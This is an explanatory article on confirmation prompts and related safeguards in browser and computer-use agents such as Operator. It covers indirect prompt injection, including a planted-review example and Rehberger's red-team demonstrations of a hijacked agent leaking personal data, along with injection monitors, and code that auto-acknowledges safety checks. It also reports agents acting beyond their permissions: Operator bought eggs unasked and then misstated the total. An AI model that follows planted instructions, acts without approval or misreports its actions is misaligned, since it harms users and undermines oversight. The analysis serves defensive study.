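# Confirmation requirements in browser and computer-use agents since 2025

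## What a confirmation requirement is and what it is meant to prevent

A browser agent is an AI system that reads web pages and acts on them for a user by clicking, typing and navigating. A computer-use agent operates a whole computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. OpenAI released a browser agent called Operator in January 2025, and other companies followed. Most of these products stop at certain points to ask for the user's approval before continuing.

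A confirmation is a pause in which the agent states what it is about to do and waits for a yes or no. A confirmation requirement is a rule that specifies which actions need one, usually payments, outgoing messages and deletions. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety document for that product, explains that the company sorted actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse them.

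### How the agent works

The agent runs in a loop. Software around the model sends it the user's task and the current screen. The model replies with an action, such as a click or some text to type. The software performs the action, captures the changed screen and sends that back. In the loop that OpenAI's *Computer use* describes for developers, this repeats until the model stops proposing actions. A confirmation comes after the model proposes an action and before the software performs it.

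Some agents use models that receive screenshots of the page and answer with coordinates. In others, software reduces the page to a numbered list of buttons, links and fields, and the model picks a number. Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, call this text-based design cheaper and more reliable for filling in forms. Its drawback is that the button labels come from whoever wrote the page, and the list can include text that a person looking at the screen never sees.

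A hijacked agent can do more harm when it is logged in to the user's accounts. An agent in the user's own browser acts under the user's name, so a shop or mail provider cannot tell its clicks from the user's. Irshad and colleagues compare it to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that is tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. Browsers have long kept websites apart so that one site cannot read another's data, but an agent has to work across sites to be useful, say by collecting ingredients on one and filling a shopping cart on another. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, warned on behalf of Google's Chrome security team that a hijacked agent with no limits on where it acts would in effect bypass that separation. Private data could then reach someone who should not have it, which is called data exfiltration.

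### Indirect prompt injection

In indirect prompt injection, someone plants instructions in content an agent reads, such as a page or an email, and the agent follows them as if the user had given them. Suppose a user asks an agent to find a well-reviewed kettle for under 40 dollars. One seller has planted a review on its product page that instructs AI assistants to choose its kettle and stop comparing. The agent complies and puts that kettle in the cart, although two better ones cost less.

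The trick works because the model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the page's contents in one stream, and nothing in that stream forces it to treat some parts as instructions and others as data. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, a survey of 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents, Michael and Roesner (2026) write that agents "unavoidably conflate instructions and data". Developers can mark page text as untrusted and train the model to give it less weight. These measures create a strong preference against following instructions in the page, but they don't guarantee that the model will ignore them. Anthropic warns in its developer documentation, *Computer use tool*, that Claude sometimes follows commands in web pages or images even when they conflict with the user's instructions.

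### Mistakes and attacks

A confirmation has to deal with two rather different dangers. One is the agent's own mistake. When OpenAI tried out Operator's model without safeguards, the errors included an email to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder with the wrong date. The other danger is an attacker's instruction. (A user who wants to do harm is a separate problem, and a confirmation cannot help with it, because that user will say yes.)

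Mistakes are the easier case because they don't normally stop the agent from asking for confirmation. An agent that has picked the wrong size of shoe will normally still recognise the last click as a purchase and ask the user to confirm it, naming the shoe. Confirmation recall, the share of cases requiring confirmation in which the agent asks, is therefore a useful measure for developers. If the agent asks in nine out of ten such cases, an attentive user has the chance to catch about nine in ten of the errors.

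An attacker can try one wording after another until something works, and whatever they plant goes into the same model that may be deciding whether to ask for confirmation and writing the question. Good average performance on ordinary tasks is therefore weak evidence of what happens under attack. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports results for Claude Opus 4.7 on a benchmark of injection attempts. The attack success rate (the share of attempts that make the agent do what the attacker wanted) was roughly 0.1% on single attempts and around 5–6% after 100 attempts that adapted to the model. These figures measure the model's resistance to injection, not any confirmation rule, but there is little reason to think that repeated attempts would help an attacker less against a confirmation rule.

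Most defences in use are probabilistic in this way, as *SPIDES* (2026) observes of browser agents. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) argues that even a minimal failure rate is unacceptable for an agent with access to email or banking. That is a strict standard, since people fall for phishing too, but one planted text can reach every agent that reads the page. OpenAI's system card for Operator makes only a modest claim for confirmations and the other protections against mistakes, describing them as "speed bumps for potential attackers".

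### Kinds of safeguard

Confirmations are one of several ways to have a person oversee an agent or to block its actions. In a takeover, the agent hands control to the user, who performs the step personally. The news site Futurism described Operator stopping in this way to have users enter their usernames and passwords. Unlike with a confirmation, the user acts on the page directly and does not have to rely on the agent's account of it. Watch mode requires less of the user. On sensitive sites, the agent works only while the user keeps the page in view and pauses otherwise.

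Some safeguards apply before a confirmation requirement does. One is a site permission, which a user or administrator grants to let the agent read or act on a given website. It doesn't specify which actions the agent takes there. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, write that these permissions tend to widen as people click "always allow", and that nothing in current products narrows them again.

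A user can also approve a plan of intended steps before the agent starts work. This timing helps because the agent has usually not yet read any hostile page. But Wang and colleagues argue that nobody can specify in advance every permission a task will need, because new sub-goals arise along the way. A plan broad enough to cover them may also permit actions an attacker wants.

When an agent refuses a task outright, the user has nothing to approve. Operator, for example, would not buy or sell stocks. A detector, which is a separate program, can also halt the agent if it finds suspicious content while scanning what the agent sees for planted instructions. The user may then be asked about that content, whether or not the agent was about to do something that needs confirmation.

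Of these, asking during the task and setting boundaries are both common. Wang and colleagues found that, as of April 2026, 15 of 21 commercial and open-source agents had approval of individual operations and 16 had configurable boundaries. Many of the 21 are coding agents, so these counts are only a rough guide to browser agents.

### Who decides when to ask

The same confirmation question can come from the agent model itself, a second model or fixed code. Google's design for Chrome, as Parker described it in December 2025, uses all three. Before the agent opens certain banking or medical sites, code checks the address against a list and the user has to confirm. The user also has to confirm before Chrome signs in to a site with a stored password, which the model has no direct access to. For purchases, payments and messages, Parker says only that the agent "will try to pause".

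In Chrome, a second model checks each action the agent proposes and vetoes any that do not serve the user's goal. This model receives a description of the proposed action but no unfiltered web content, so a planted review cannot reach it directly. After repeated failures, the agent can hand control back to the user.

Persuasive wording has no effect on fixed code, but a list catches only the sites on it. Code can also check the structure of an action. The system that Irshad and colleagues built, for example, checks whether a click submits a form, regardless of the button's label. Many decisions still depend on meaning, though. A rule about form submissions cannot determine whether a message gives away too much, because that depends on what the message contains and who receives it.

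A model can try to make such a judgement, but an attacker can then try to sway it. The problem is worst when the agent's own model decides, because the planted text that changed its goal may also change its judgement of whether the next step needs the user's confirmation. Wang and colleagues think a second model only moves the problem, because it is open to the same kind of manipulation. Google's reviewer partly answers this objection because it does not see the page. This protects it from text planted there, but Parker concedes that it also leaves the reviewer with less context to judge by.

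### One purchase, from search to payment

The kettle shows where each safeguard could act. No single product necessarily has all of them.

| Step | Safeguards that could act |
|---|---|
| The user asks for a kettle under 40 dollars | Refusal, if the developer bars the task; approval of a plan |
| The agent opens a shop's website | Site permission; a confirmation if the site is on a list of sensitive ones |
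| It reads product pages and reviews | A pause triggered by a detector |
| It puts a kettle in the cart | A veto from a second model, if the item does not fit the request |
| It signs in to the user's account | Takeover for the password; a confirmation before the browser fills it in |
| It fills in the address and card details | Watch mode; takeover |
| It places the order | Confirmation; takeover for the final click |

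Google's example, a search for T-shirts, ends with the agent pausing at the payment page and offering the user a button to take over the task.

If the planted review is put back in and the detector misses it, the agent chooses the seller's kettle. The final confirmation correctly shows a real kettle priced under 40 dollars, so the user has no reason to refuse. If the agent had picked a toaster by mistake, the same confirmation would have exposed the error. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the general point that the information someone needs to judge an action may not be in the action itself.

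### What has to hold for a confirmation to stop an attack

A confirmation stops an attack only if it appears, appears before the harm, describes the action truthfully, and the user reads it.

In late spring 2026, Michael and Roesner noticed that the Claude chatbot had created an email draft without asking, even though they had set a permission to "Needs approval". The browser's log showed that the request had been tagged as requiring no approval. A draft does little damage and no attacker was involved, but users could stop this behaviour only by blocking the tool.

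A confirmation that works correctly can still come too late to prevent harm. Asking the user before payment does not stop an agent from leaking the user's address while it is still reading reviews. Opening a URL can leak private data, since the URL itself may contain it, so Chrome restricts URLs composed by the model to known, public ones. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic learned of three similar flaws in Claude Code, its agent for programmers. In each, code from a project could run before the user had said whether to trust the project. Anthropic fixed this by leaving the project's settings unread until the user had answered.

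On truthfulness, Irshad and colleagues offer a small formal model. Let θ(a) be the true parameters of an action a: what it does, on which site, for which recipient and in what amount. Let σ be the description that the user sees. Existing confirmations, they argue, compute

σ = f(ℓ, m),

where ℓ is a label from the page and m is text from the model. An attacker can influence both, and wins whenever σ looks harmless while θ(a) is not. In their example a button labelled "Save draft" submits a bank transfer, and the confirmation duly asks about saving a draft. Their alternative computes

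σ = g(θ(a), I),

where I is the instruction the user typed. The browser reads the recipient and amount from the form itself and shows them in its own frame, which the page cannot alter. It compares them again at the moment of sending, in case the page has swapped them after the user approved.

In tests on 24 scenarios, attacks succeeded 68% to 100% of the time without this mechanism, depending on the model, and never with it. Agents completed 78% of the legitimate tasks. The benchmark is small, and the people who built the defence also built the test. The tests also used an automatic stand-in for the person approving, so the result assumes that somebody reads the card.

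Asking for confirmation doesn't ensure that the user makes an informed decision. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic says that its default of asking before every command or file change leads to approval fatigue, the tendency of people who face frequent requests to approve them without reading. Users approved roughly 93% of Claude Code's requests, though many of those requests presumably deserved approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which looks at how software practitioners make these decisions, cautions against treating repeated approval as a sign of growing trust, since it may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep working. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds 31 reports, out of 290, in which the request showed a command without its effect on the user's files, so reading it carefully might not have helped.

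A developer who wants to be sure that an agent asks for confirmation when it should will make it ask more often, and each extra request makes the user less likely to read carefully. One response is automatic approval, in which a model screens each action and asks the user only about those it flags. This spares the user many requests, but a model again decides when to ask. Michael and Roesner complain that commercial agents often leave users to choose between constant requests and an automatic reviewer they can barely inspect or control.

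## Operator, January to May 2025

OpenAI released Operator on 23 January 2025 to US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, which cost $200 a month. The user typed a task into a chat window and could watch the agent work in a browser next to it. The browser ran on OpenAI's servers, so Operator could access the user's accounts only after the user logged in to them through that browser. By default, those logins carried over to later sessions. The software developer Simon Willison wrote in *ChatGPT Operator* (2025) that this default made him nervous because people easily forget to clear their logins.

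### Tasks, actions and ways to handle them

Before writing its rules, OpenAI separated tasks from actions. A task is the user's goal, such as buying a new pair of shoes, and actions are the steps towards it, such as searching, opening the checkout page and completing the purchase. OpenAI graded both by how much harm a mistake could do and how easily it could be reversed. A buyer who received the wrong shoes would be annoyed but could probably return them, so OpenAI let Operator buy shoes with a safeguard on the purchase itself. It judged stock trading too risky to allow even with such a safeguard.

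The system card gives only examples of these grades, so outsiders cannot check how OpenAI rated a particular action. The card and the launch announcement, OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), do show how OpenAI handled the main cases.

| Handling | What it covered | Result in OpenAI's launch tests |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Banking transactions, stock trades, high-stakes decisions such as judging a job application | Refused 94% of such tasks |
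| Takeover | Passwords, payment details, CAPTCHAs (the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots) | None given |
| Watch mode | Email and financial sites | None given |
| Confirmation | Purchases, messages, deletions and similar final steps | Asked in 92% of the cases that called for it |
| No pause | Adding items to a cart and other intermediate steps | None given |

The categories overlap. OpenAI put financial sites under watch mode and also barred banking transactions, so presumably a user could have Operator look something up at a bank but not move money. If Operator failed to refuse a barred task, it could still ask for confirmation at the last step. But the same model makes both judgements, so whatever made it misread a bank transfer the first time may well do so again. The share of barred tasks that get past both checks may well be higher than the roughly one in 200 obtained by multiplying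 the two failure rates, 6% and 8%.

OpenAI said that Operator did not collect or screenshot what the user entered during a takeover, so a password typed this way did not reach the model. Willison's *Introducing Operator* (2025) describes OpenAI's staff using a takeover to enter credit card details in the launch demonstration. A takeover did not limit what Operator could do afterwards. Once a user had logged in to a shop that stored their card, Operator could pay there without another takeover.

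Watch mode paused the agent if the user became inactive, even with the page open. On Gmail, for example, users saw a warning that the site handled sensitive data and could either keep the task paused or monitor it. But a user can keep the page open without following the agent's actions. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a user study of manipulative website design, people supervised agents through a split screen like Operator's. Eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and they often missed actions because the screen changed too quickly.

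### Where the confirmation line fell

In its announcement, OpenAI promised a confirmation before any "significant" action. It was more specific in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before any user's request. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, obtained a copy within days of the launch. Willison published the main passages in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* (2025) and thought them better written than any official documentation. A longer copy, *OpenAI Operator System Prompt*, contains the same passages and is dated 24 January 2025.

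OpenAI told Operator to ask for confirmation "before the final step of any task with external side effects". Its examples were submitting purchases, deleting things, editing data, making appointments, sending messages, managing accounts and moving files. It told Operator not to ask before intermediate steps, such as adding items to a cart.

This rule requires confirmation only when an action would change something outside the session. Adding an item to a cart is exempt because the user can remove it, whereas placing an order charges a card and starts a shipment. The exemption also reduces the number of questions. Someone ordering 25 grocery items is asked to confirm once, but would be asked 26 times if each addition to the cart also needed approval.

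Operator makes many choices before the user hears about any of them. Participants in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* complained that it asked them before placing an order but had already picked among several valid options without consulting them. The study links this to manipulation, since a misleading default or hidden term is more likely to go unnoticed when the agent chooses alone. A confirmation that gives the product and price may not mention a subscription that the shop preselected.

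The instructions about hostile pages are harder to reconcile with each other. OpenAI told Operator to ignore any instructions on the screen, "even from the user", and a few sentences later told it to confirm with the user before following instructions from emails or websites. If Operator ignored an instruction, it would have nothing to confirm. In OpenAI's system card example, a test inbox held an email telling the agent to fill in a survey, and Operator checked with the user before opening the link. OpenAI presents this as a successful defence, and the user did get the chance to say no. However, Operator's question described the email as coming from the user and the survey as something the user had requested. The tester may have sent the email, but if a stranger had, the user would have been deciding based on a false account of who wanted the survey done.

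Most of these rules were instructions to the model. Willison was amused that OpenAI's way of keeping Operator from solving CAPTCHAs was to tell it not to. Training reinforced some of the rules. OpenAI writes in *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), its research post about the model behind Operator, that it trained the model to ask before finalising anything with outside effects. For gambling, OpenAI both told Operator to refuse and blocked many gambling sites in software. It describes no comparable block for purchases. Whether the user was asked before paying depended on the model recognising that it was about to pay.

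### Mistakes in 100 tasks

To see how often users would need protection from the agent's errors, OpenAI ran the model without safeguards on 100 prompts that resembled the expected use, such as shopping and managing email. It found 13 errors that caused some nuisance, eight of which users could have undone within a few minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible, or possibly severe. Besides the misdirected email and the misdated medication reminder, the model twice stripped labels from emails in bulk and once ordered the wrong item for a food delivery.

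Five severe errors in 100 prompts are consistent with a true rate of about 2% to 11%. The measured rate also depends on OpenAI's guess about what people would ask for, since nobody outside the company had used the product yet.

OpenAI writes that confirmations "reduced the risk by approximately 90%". It doesn't explain how it got this number, or whether "risk" refers to all 13 errors or only to the five worse ones. If the reduction applies to the five, the rate of severe errors falls from one task in 20 to about one in 200. A single user might accept that rate for grocery shopping, but it would still mean about 5,000 severe errors across a million tasks.

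The 90% is suspiciously close to the 92% recall that OpenAI measured separately. The two would roughly agree if users caught every mistake that a confirmation showed them, which is optimistic. All five severe errors involved actions on the system prompt's list, so each should have triggered a confirmation. Whether it would have helped depends on what the question contained. In one of OpenAI's published examples, Operator tells the user that it has selected all the emails under a certain label and asks whether to delete them. The question doesn't include the number of emails or their contents. A user could notice a wrong label from the question, but would have to check the browser window to notice a wrong selection. For the medication reminder, the question would have had to include the date, and the user would have had to remember the right one.

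### How often Operator asked

OpenAI tested confirmation recall on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. The final model asked for confirmation in 92% of cases on average. If all 607 tasks required confirmation, it proceeded without asking in roughly 49. OpenAI published no matching figure for unnecessary questions, so the result does not show whether the model asked selectively or just asked often. Willison noticed that the version in the launch demonstration asked frequently.

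For a single purchase, 92% sounds reassuring. Over ten required confirmations, the expected number of misses is 10 × 0.08 = 0.8. If the misses are independent of one another, the chance that all ten confirmations appear is

0.92¹⁰ ≈ 0.43.

So a user who had Operator handle a total of ten purchases, messages and deletions in a month would more likely than not have at least one go through without being asked to confirm it.

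Assuming independence simplifies the calculation but is probably wrong. Without that assumption, the chance of seeing all ten questions could be anywhere from 20% to 92%. It is 20% if no run of ten contains more than one miss, and 92% if misses always occur together, so that a user sees either all ten questions or none. The expected number of misses per run is 0.8 throughout this range, but they could be spread across many users who each miss one question or concentrated among a few who miss nearly all of theirs.

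Missed confirmations probably cluster to some extent. If Operator fails to recognise an unusual button as a final step, it will probably fail on the same button again, so ten changes on one website are closer to one trial than to ten. The 92% recall is also an average over very different kinds of action. In a hypothetical case, perfect recall in 18 categories and 20% recall in the other two would also average 92%. Someone who only shopped might then see every confirmation, while someone who worked mostly in one of the two weak categories would see very few.

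The wording of a request could also suppress several confirmations at once. OpenAI ran the same model on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, with a prompt that it published alongside the results. The prompt gave the model full authority to act and asked it not to seek confirmation because nobody would be watching. A question would only have stalled the automated test, but the instruction also suggests that OpenAI expected a sentence in the prompt to influence whether the model asked. Operator's users could save custom instructions for all sites or for particular ones, and a carelessly phrased instruction might have affected every task it applied to.

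Some of the misses happened to paying customers. In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), a columnist recounts asking Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. Operator needed logins for the columnist's grocery accounts, which had credit cards on file. It found eggs for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order, then switched to the delivery service Instacart and bought a dozen for $13.19, or $31.43 with fees and a tip. The columnist had walked away from the computer and learned of the purchase from a credit card alert. Operator reported the order afterwards but gave the wrong total, $19.68.

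No attacker was involved, and the rule was clear, since submitting purchases comes first in the system prompt's list. Confirmation was the only safeguard left. The task was ordinary shopping, so Operator had no reason to refuse it. The stored card meant the user didn't need to take over at payment, and watch mode evidently did not apply, since the agent carried on with nobody at the screen. OpenAI told The Washington Post that it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". It promised stricter requirements for transactions and better detection of ambiguous requests, where the model should ask by default. The request for eggs was arguably ambiguous, because "find the cheapest" can mean "look" or "get me" depending on the speaker.

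### Tests with planted instructions

OpenAI's staff first tried to break a version of the model with no safeguards. Outside testers in twenty countries then attacked a version with the first protections in place. To avoid real damage, they sometimes used mock websites, databases and emails. OpenAI cautions that the results may not reflect the worst that could happen in real use.

To make its measurements repeatable, OpenAI collected 31 scenarios in which earlier versions of the model had followed planted instructions at least once. Without mitigations, the model was susceptible in 62% of them. Warnings in the prompt alone reduced this to 47%, and further work on the model reduced it to 23% in the final model, or about seven scenarios. OpenAI reviewed these by hand and considered only one truly concerning. A separate safeguard, the injection monitor, caught that one, and watch mode would also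 have covered it.

The 23% could be higher or lower than the chance that a hostile web page succeeds. Every scenario had worked on some earlier version, which makes the set harder than a random sample of attacks. But the scenarios were fixed, and OpenAI had presumably seen them while improving the model, whereas a real attacker can write new ones. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested different attacks in a desktop sandbox and found Operator the most resistant of the agents compared, with an attack success rate of 7.6%.

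The injection monitor was a second model, which OpenAI tuned to miss as few injections as possible. It caught 76 of 77 injection attempts from the testing sessions (99% recall), and the one it missed was a borderline case that had not worked on Operator. It raised 46 false alarms on 13,704 harmless screens from normal use, about one in 300.

That rate is low per screen, but if false alarms occur independently, a task with 50 screens has about a 15% chance of at least one. The share of alarms that are genuine depends on how common attacks are. If one screen in 10,000 contains a planted instruction, the monitor would raise about one true alarm and 34 false ones over 10,000 screens. OpenAI reports a precision of 90%, meaning that nine in ten alarms were genuine, but that figure comes from a test set where attacks were far more common than in normal browsing. A user who saw only false alarms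 for weeks would have good reason to start dismissing them.

Willison reproduced one early false alarm. A user was making a meme with a caption about being able to assist with any request, and the monitor treated the caption as a possible instruction to the agent. The dialog showed the caption with a warning that it might conflict with the user's own instructions, and buttons to keep the task paused or to mark the text as safe and resume. Because the user had written the caption, the alarm was easy to recognize as false.

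After testers discovered new attacks in one session, OpenAI raised the monitor's recall, the share of attempted attacks it caught in the test, from 79% to 99% within a day. OpenAI made that improvement after learning about the attacks, so 79% may be the better guide to how the monitor would perform against attacks the company hasn't seen yet.

### Rehberger's test

Rehberger paid for a month of ChatGPT Pro to test the safeguards against his own injections. His February 2025 blog post on Embrace The Red, *ChatGPT Operator*, describes three kinds of prompt he encountered.

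- **A request to monitor the agent.** This asked him to keep an eye on what Operator was typing and clicking. He saw it on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and on Outlook. He could not work out exactly what triggered it, and guessed that software was looking for personal data on the screen and not just checking the site's address. It left the user to spot the problem.
- **A question in the chat.** Operator asked whether to perform a particular action, usually just before the click that would complete it. In one test, the planted text had already taken Operator to a settings page and had it fill in a field before the question appeared. The user learned which action came next.
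- **A separate dialog that halted the session.** This typically came up when Operator moved from one website to another in the middle of a complex request. At its best it explained exactly what was about to happen and why it was asking. Most of the time it gave only a general warning that websites might contain conflicting instructions, without identifying the site or the instruction. A delay of 20 seconds or more could precede it, which Rehberger took as a sign of further checks in the background.

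The general warning puts the user in a worse position than the meme-maker. A user who has asked an agent to read a long discussion thread, and is then told only that some website may contain conflicting instructions, cannot tell whether to stop. They can read the whole thread themselves or click to continue.

Operator usually asked for confirmation before a final step. Rehberger's attempts to make it press a button that changed something in the user's account generally failed because it asked in the chat first. The one exception was his first attempt to change his GitHub status through a planted instruction, when Operator made the change without asking. He could not reproduce this. A single lapse that does not recur is about what one would expect from a confirmation rule with 92% recall.

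In his demonstrations, a hijacked Operator collected personal details, such as an email address, home address or phone number, from the user's logged-in accounts on several well-known websites. The details reached an outsider without any confirmation. Willison noted that Operator tended to ask before submitting a form, but that this protection did not cover data that left the browser without a submission.

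Better recall would not have solved this problem. OpenAI's rule required Operator to ask the user before the final step and told it not to ask before intermediate ones. Reading a profile page and entering text somewhere else both look like intermediate steps, so an agent that followed the rule perfectly could still have leaked the data without asking. The rule suits purchases, where the harm comes at the final step, but a leak can happen earlier. Operator was also instructed to confirm before following instructions from websites. That instruction should have applied here, but following it depended on the same model that the planted text had already hijacked.

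The injection monitor reacted during some of the tests. Rehberger tried again a few days later to see whether it had learned from them, and his attempts often still worked, partly because he had refined them. He sent OpenAI the details and videos about three weeks before publishing, within about a week of the launch. The demonstrations kept working fairly reliably for about two more weeks, then stopped. He did not know what OpenAI had changed, and he thought it very likely that other ways around the safeguards remained.

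The test suggests that OpenAI was about right to call confirmations, watch mode and refusals "speed bumps" for attackers. Most of the protection against injections came from the model's own resistance and the monitor. Since 23% of scenarios got past the model and the monitor missed 1%, only about two attempts in a thousand would get past both. But this again assumes that the layers fail independently, and an attacker can keep looking for an attempt that defeats both. Rehberger apparently found one in only a few days. He complained that the safeguards tended to act just before the agent did something dangerous, when it was already following an attacker's instructions.

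### The o3 version

On 23 May 2025, OpenAI replaced Operator's GPT-4o-based model with one based on o3, its newer reasoning model, while the developer version kept the old model. OpenAI had given the o3 version additional training on when to ask for confirmation and when to refuse. In an addendum to its o3 system card, OpenAI (2025) reported results on the same tests as in January. The o3 version ran until that summer, when OpenAI folded Operator into ChatGPT agent and measured confirmations again.

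| Test | January version | May version |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation recall | 92% | 94% |
| Susceptibility in the injection scenarios | 23% | 20% |
| Unnecessary refusals | 30% | 13% |

With 94% recall, the chance of getting all ten of ten confirmations rises from 43% to about 54%, again assuming independence. Operator now asked for confirmation in every financial transaction in the test, which fits what OpenAI had promised after the egg purchase. All the remaining misses were therefore on other kinds of action, which is direct evidence that misses cluster by category. OpenAI did not disclose how many financial transactions the test contained. If they made up one category of average size, there were about 30, and a perfect score on 30 tasks would still be compatible with a true miss rate of nearly 10%.

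For injections, the improvement from 23% to 20% is a difference of about one scenario out of 31, too small to show that the new model was more resistant. The injection monitor did not change, but OpenAI now described it as "the primary layer of defense", with confirmations, watch mode and refusals as base layers.

OpenAI also wrote that confirmations address most of the risk of Operator accidentally revealing private data, and that a manual review of nine scenarios found little remaining risk. This is plausible for accidents, since an agent that puts the wrong address in an email or order form still has to ask the user before sending it. The leak that Rehberger had demonstrated three months earlier involved no step that required confirmation. OpenAI does not describe the nine scenarios, so it is unclear whether any of them resembled Rehberger's.

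## Computer-use tools sold to developers, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI supplied all of Operator: the model, the browser, and the chat window where questions appeared. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also sell access to their models through an API, which lets a developer's own software send requests to a model. When developers use an API, their software runs the agent's loop on a machine they control.

When the model outputs a request to confirm an order, the developer's program receives it as data. The user sees the request only if the developer has built a screen to show it, and the agent waits for an answer only if the developer has written code to make it wait. OpenAI's 92% confirmation recall for Operator measured how often the model produced such requests, so even a perfect score would not show that users of a developer's product saw them. Google suggests its tool for repetitive data entry and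 website testing, which companies often run unattended, so there may be nobody to confirm an action.

### Anthropic's tool

Anthropic released its computer-use tool in October 2024, three months before Operator. The company argued that it was better to introduce computer use while its models needed only modest safeguards than to add it later to a much riskier model. It had already identified prompt injection as a concern, and Willison noted on launch day that the documentation carried a warning to developers about it in a big red box.

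Anthropic now lists four precautions for developers to consider. Three limit what the agent can reach: running it on an isolated machine, keeping login details away from it, and letting it visit only approved websites. The fourth is to have a human confirm decisions with meaningful real-world consequences and anything that needs affirmative consent, such as accepting cookies, completing financial transactions or agreeing to terms of service. The software works the same whether or not the developer follows this advice.

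Claude can also return several actions in one response, which the developer's software performs in order. Suppose one response contains three clicks that choose a delivery date, accept the shop's terms and place the order. Software that asks for approval once per response might show the user only the delivery date and then perform all three clicks. Anthropic therefore tells developers who use confirmations to check before each action.

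As a default safeguard, classifiers scan the screenshots and other results that the developer's software sends back, much as Operator's injection monitor does for that product. If they flag a possible injection, they steer Claude to check whether the instruction really came from the user before acting on it. In September 2025, Anthropic described a stricter response, in which Claude would ask the user for confirmation before its next action. The newer wording seems to let Claude resolve some cases by checking the user's request instead. That would spare users some false alarms, but it relies more on the judgment of a model that has just read the suspicious text.

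Developers can ask Anthropic's support team to turn off the classifiers, which Anthropic suggests for uses with no human in the loop. In its own browser product, Anthropic uses a second classifier to check every action before it runs. The classifiers it describes to developers check input from the screen, so an ordinary purchase on a legitimate page would contain nothing for them to flag.

### OpenAI's three checks

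In March 2025, OpenAI made the model behind Operator available to developers. Its *New tools for building agents* introduced computer use as a built-in tool alongside web search and file search. Willison (2025) realised the same day that developers would probably have to run their own isolated environment, as with Anthropic's tool.

OpenAI added a formal way to warn the developer's software. Microsoft, which offers the same interface on its own cloud, documents the checks involved. One cycle works as follows:

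1. The developer's software sends a screenshot and, optionally, the address of the current page.
2. The system runs three checks. The first looks for malicious instructions in the screenshot. The second compares the site's domain with the conversation so far and looks for one that seems irrelevant to the task. The third looks for a sensitive domain.
3. The model returns its next action. If a check has fired, the response also contains a list called `pending_safety_checks`, in which each entry has an identifier, a code naming the problem and a message.
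4. The developer's software can show the message to the user and wait for a decision.
5. To continue, the software sends the identifiers back as acknowledged, along with the next screenshot.

If the software leaves out the acknowledgement, the API rejects the request. In the forum thread *Computer tool has unacknowledged safety check*, a developer whose agent was operating Windows kept getting this error when the agent had to click on an icon. The developer asked how to stop the error or have the agent ignore it.

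Developers can clear the error with a few lines of code, because acknowledging a check only requires copying its identifier. The starter program in *Drive a browser with OpenAI Computer Use*, a guide from the browser-hosting company Steel, acknowledges every check automatically. Steel advises developers to turn this off in production and require human approval for each check. OpenAI receives the same identifier either way and cannot tell from it whether anyone read the warning.

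The domain checks also depend on the developer, since they work only if the software sends the page's address. A developer who leaves out the address loses two of the three checks, and a desktop program may have no address to send.

None of the three checks tests whether the agent is about to spend money. For that, the interface relied on the model to ask for confirmation, as OpenAI had trained it to do before sensitive steps such as entering login details. The model's requests and the API's checks could fail to match. In another forum thread, *How to Acknowledge “Confirming action with user” When No pending_safety_checks Are Present?*, a developer reported that the model's reasoning summary mentioned confirming an action with the user, but the API returned only a request for a screenshot and an empty list of checks. The developer found no way to answer, and repeating the request ended the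 task. This is one person's report. The problem would not arise in a chat product, where the user can type "yes".

Letting the model operate a whole computer also made mistakes more likely. The early 2025 model completed 38.1% of desktop tasks on the OSWorld benchmark, against 72.4% for humans, and 58.1% of website tasks on the WebArena benchmark, against 78.2% for humans. It was further behind people on the desktop, where a mistake can also affect local files and system settings. Orgo, a company that rents out computers for agents, reports that OpenAI shut down this preview model on 23 July 2026.

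### OpenAI's current rules

OpenAI now gives developers much more detailed rules, and it tells them to enforce the rules in their own software. Its principle is that "the model's request to act is not user permission". Instructions to the model can support the developer's controls but not replace them. OpenAI sorts actions into three levels:

- **The user takes over** for the final step of changing a password, and for getting past a safety barrier such as a browser's warning about an insecure connection.
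- **The agent asks immediately before acting** when it is about to confirm a financial transaction, delete data, send a message, install new software, change who has access to an account, or solve a CAPTCHA, among other things.
- **Permission in the original request can be enough** for logging in to a site the user named, uploading or renaming files, or passing an age check.

Purchases are on the second level, so the agent should ask before paying, even if the user wrote "buy me the cheapest eggs". The rule for CAPTCHAs, by contrast, has loosened. Operator handed them to the user, but a developer's agent may now solve them after asking.

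The rule on private data is stricter than Operator's. OpenAI counts typing sensitive data into a form as sending it, because a page can read a field before the form is submitted. Opening a URL containing such data also counts. The agent should ask first unless the user has already approved that specific use. Operator's rule did not require the agent to ask at this point, and Rehberger's demonstrations exploited that. A hijacked model may still fail to apply the new rule, but a developer can enforce part of it in code, for instance by checking whatever the agent is about to type against the address and phone number in the user's profile.

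One OpenAI sample program lets the agent take screenshots and click a single control on a parcel pickup page, and blocks all other actions. It rechecks the control's position just before clicking, in case the page has changed since the approval. A pending safety check stops the program altogether, and OpenAI tells developers to add a human approval step only if their application can handle it.

In another sample, an agent makes a visitor badge. The software passes each action to a function named `confirm`, which allows the agent to type the name Mira and click one button without involving a person. This is sensible for a task with only one correct outcome, but it means a developer can truthfully say that an agent confirms every action when nobody has approved any of them.

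For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI recommends a different design, in which the model writes a short program to operate the screen. OpenAI warns that one script can perform many actions, so a check before the script runs may miss an important one. Its demonstration prints each script and waits for someone to type "yes". Most shoppers would not spot a payment in 40 lines of code, though a programmer might. OpenAI calls the prompt a conservative demonstration and says a real product must apply the rules to individual actions.

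### Google's marked actions

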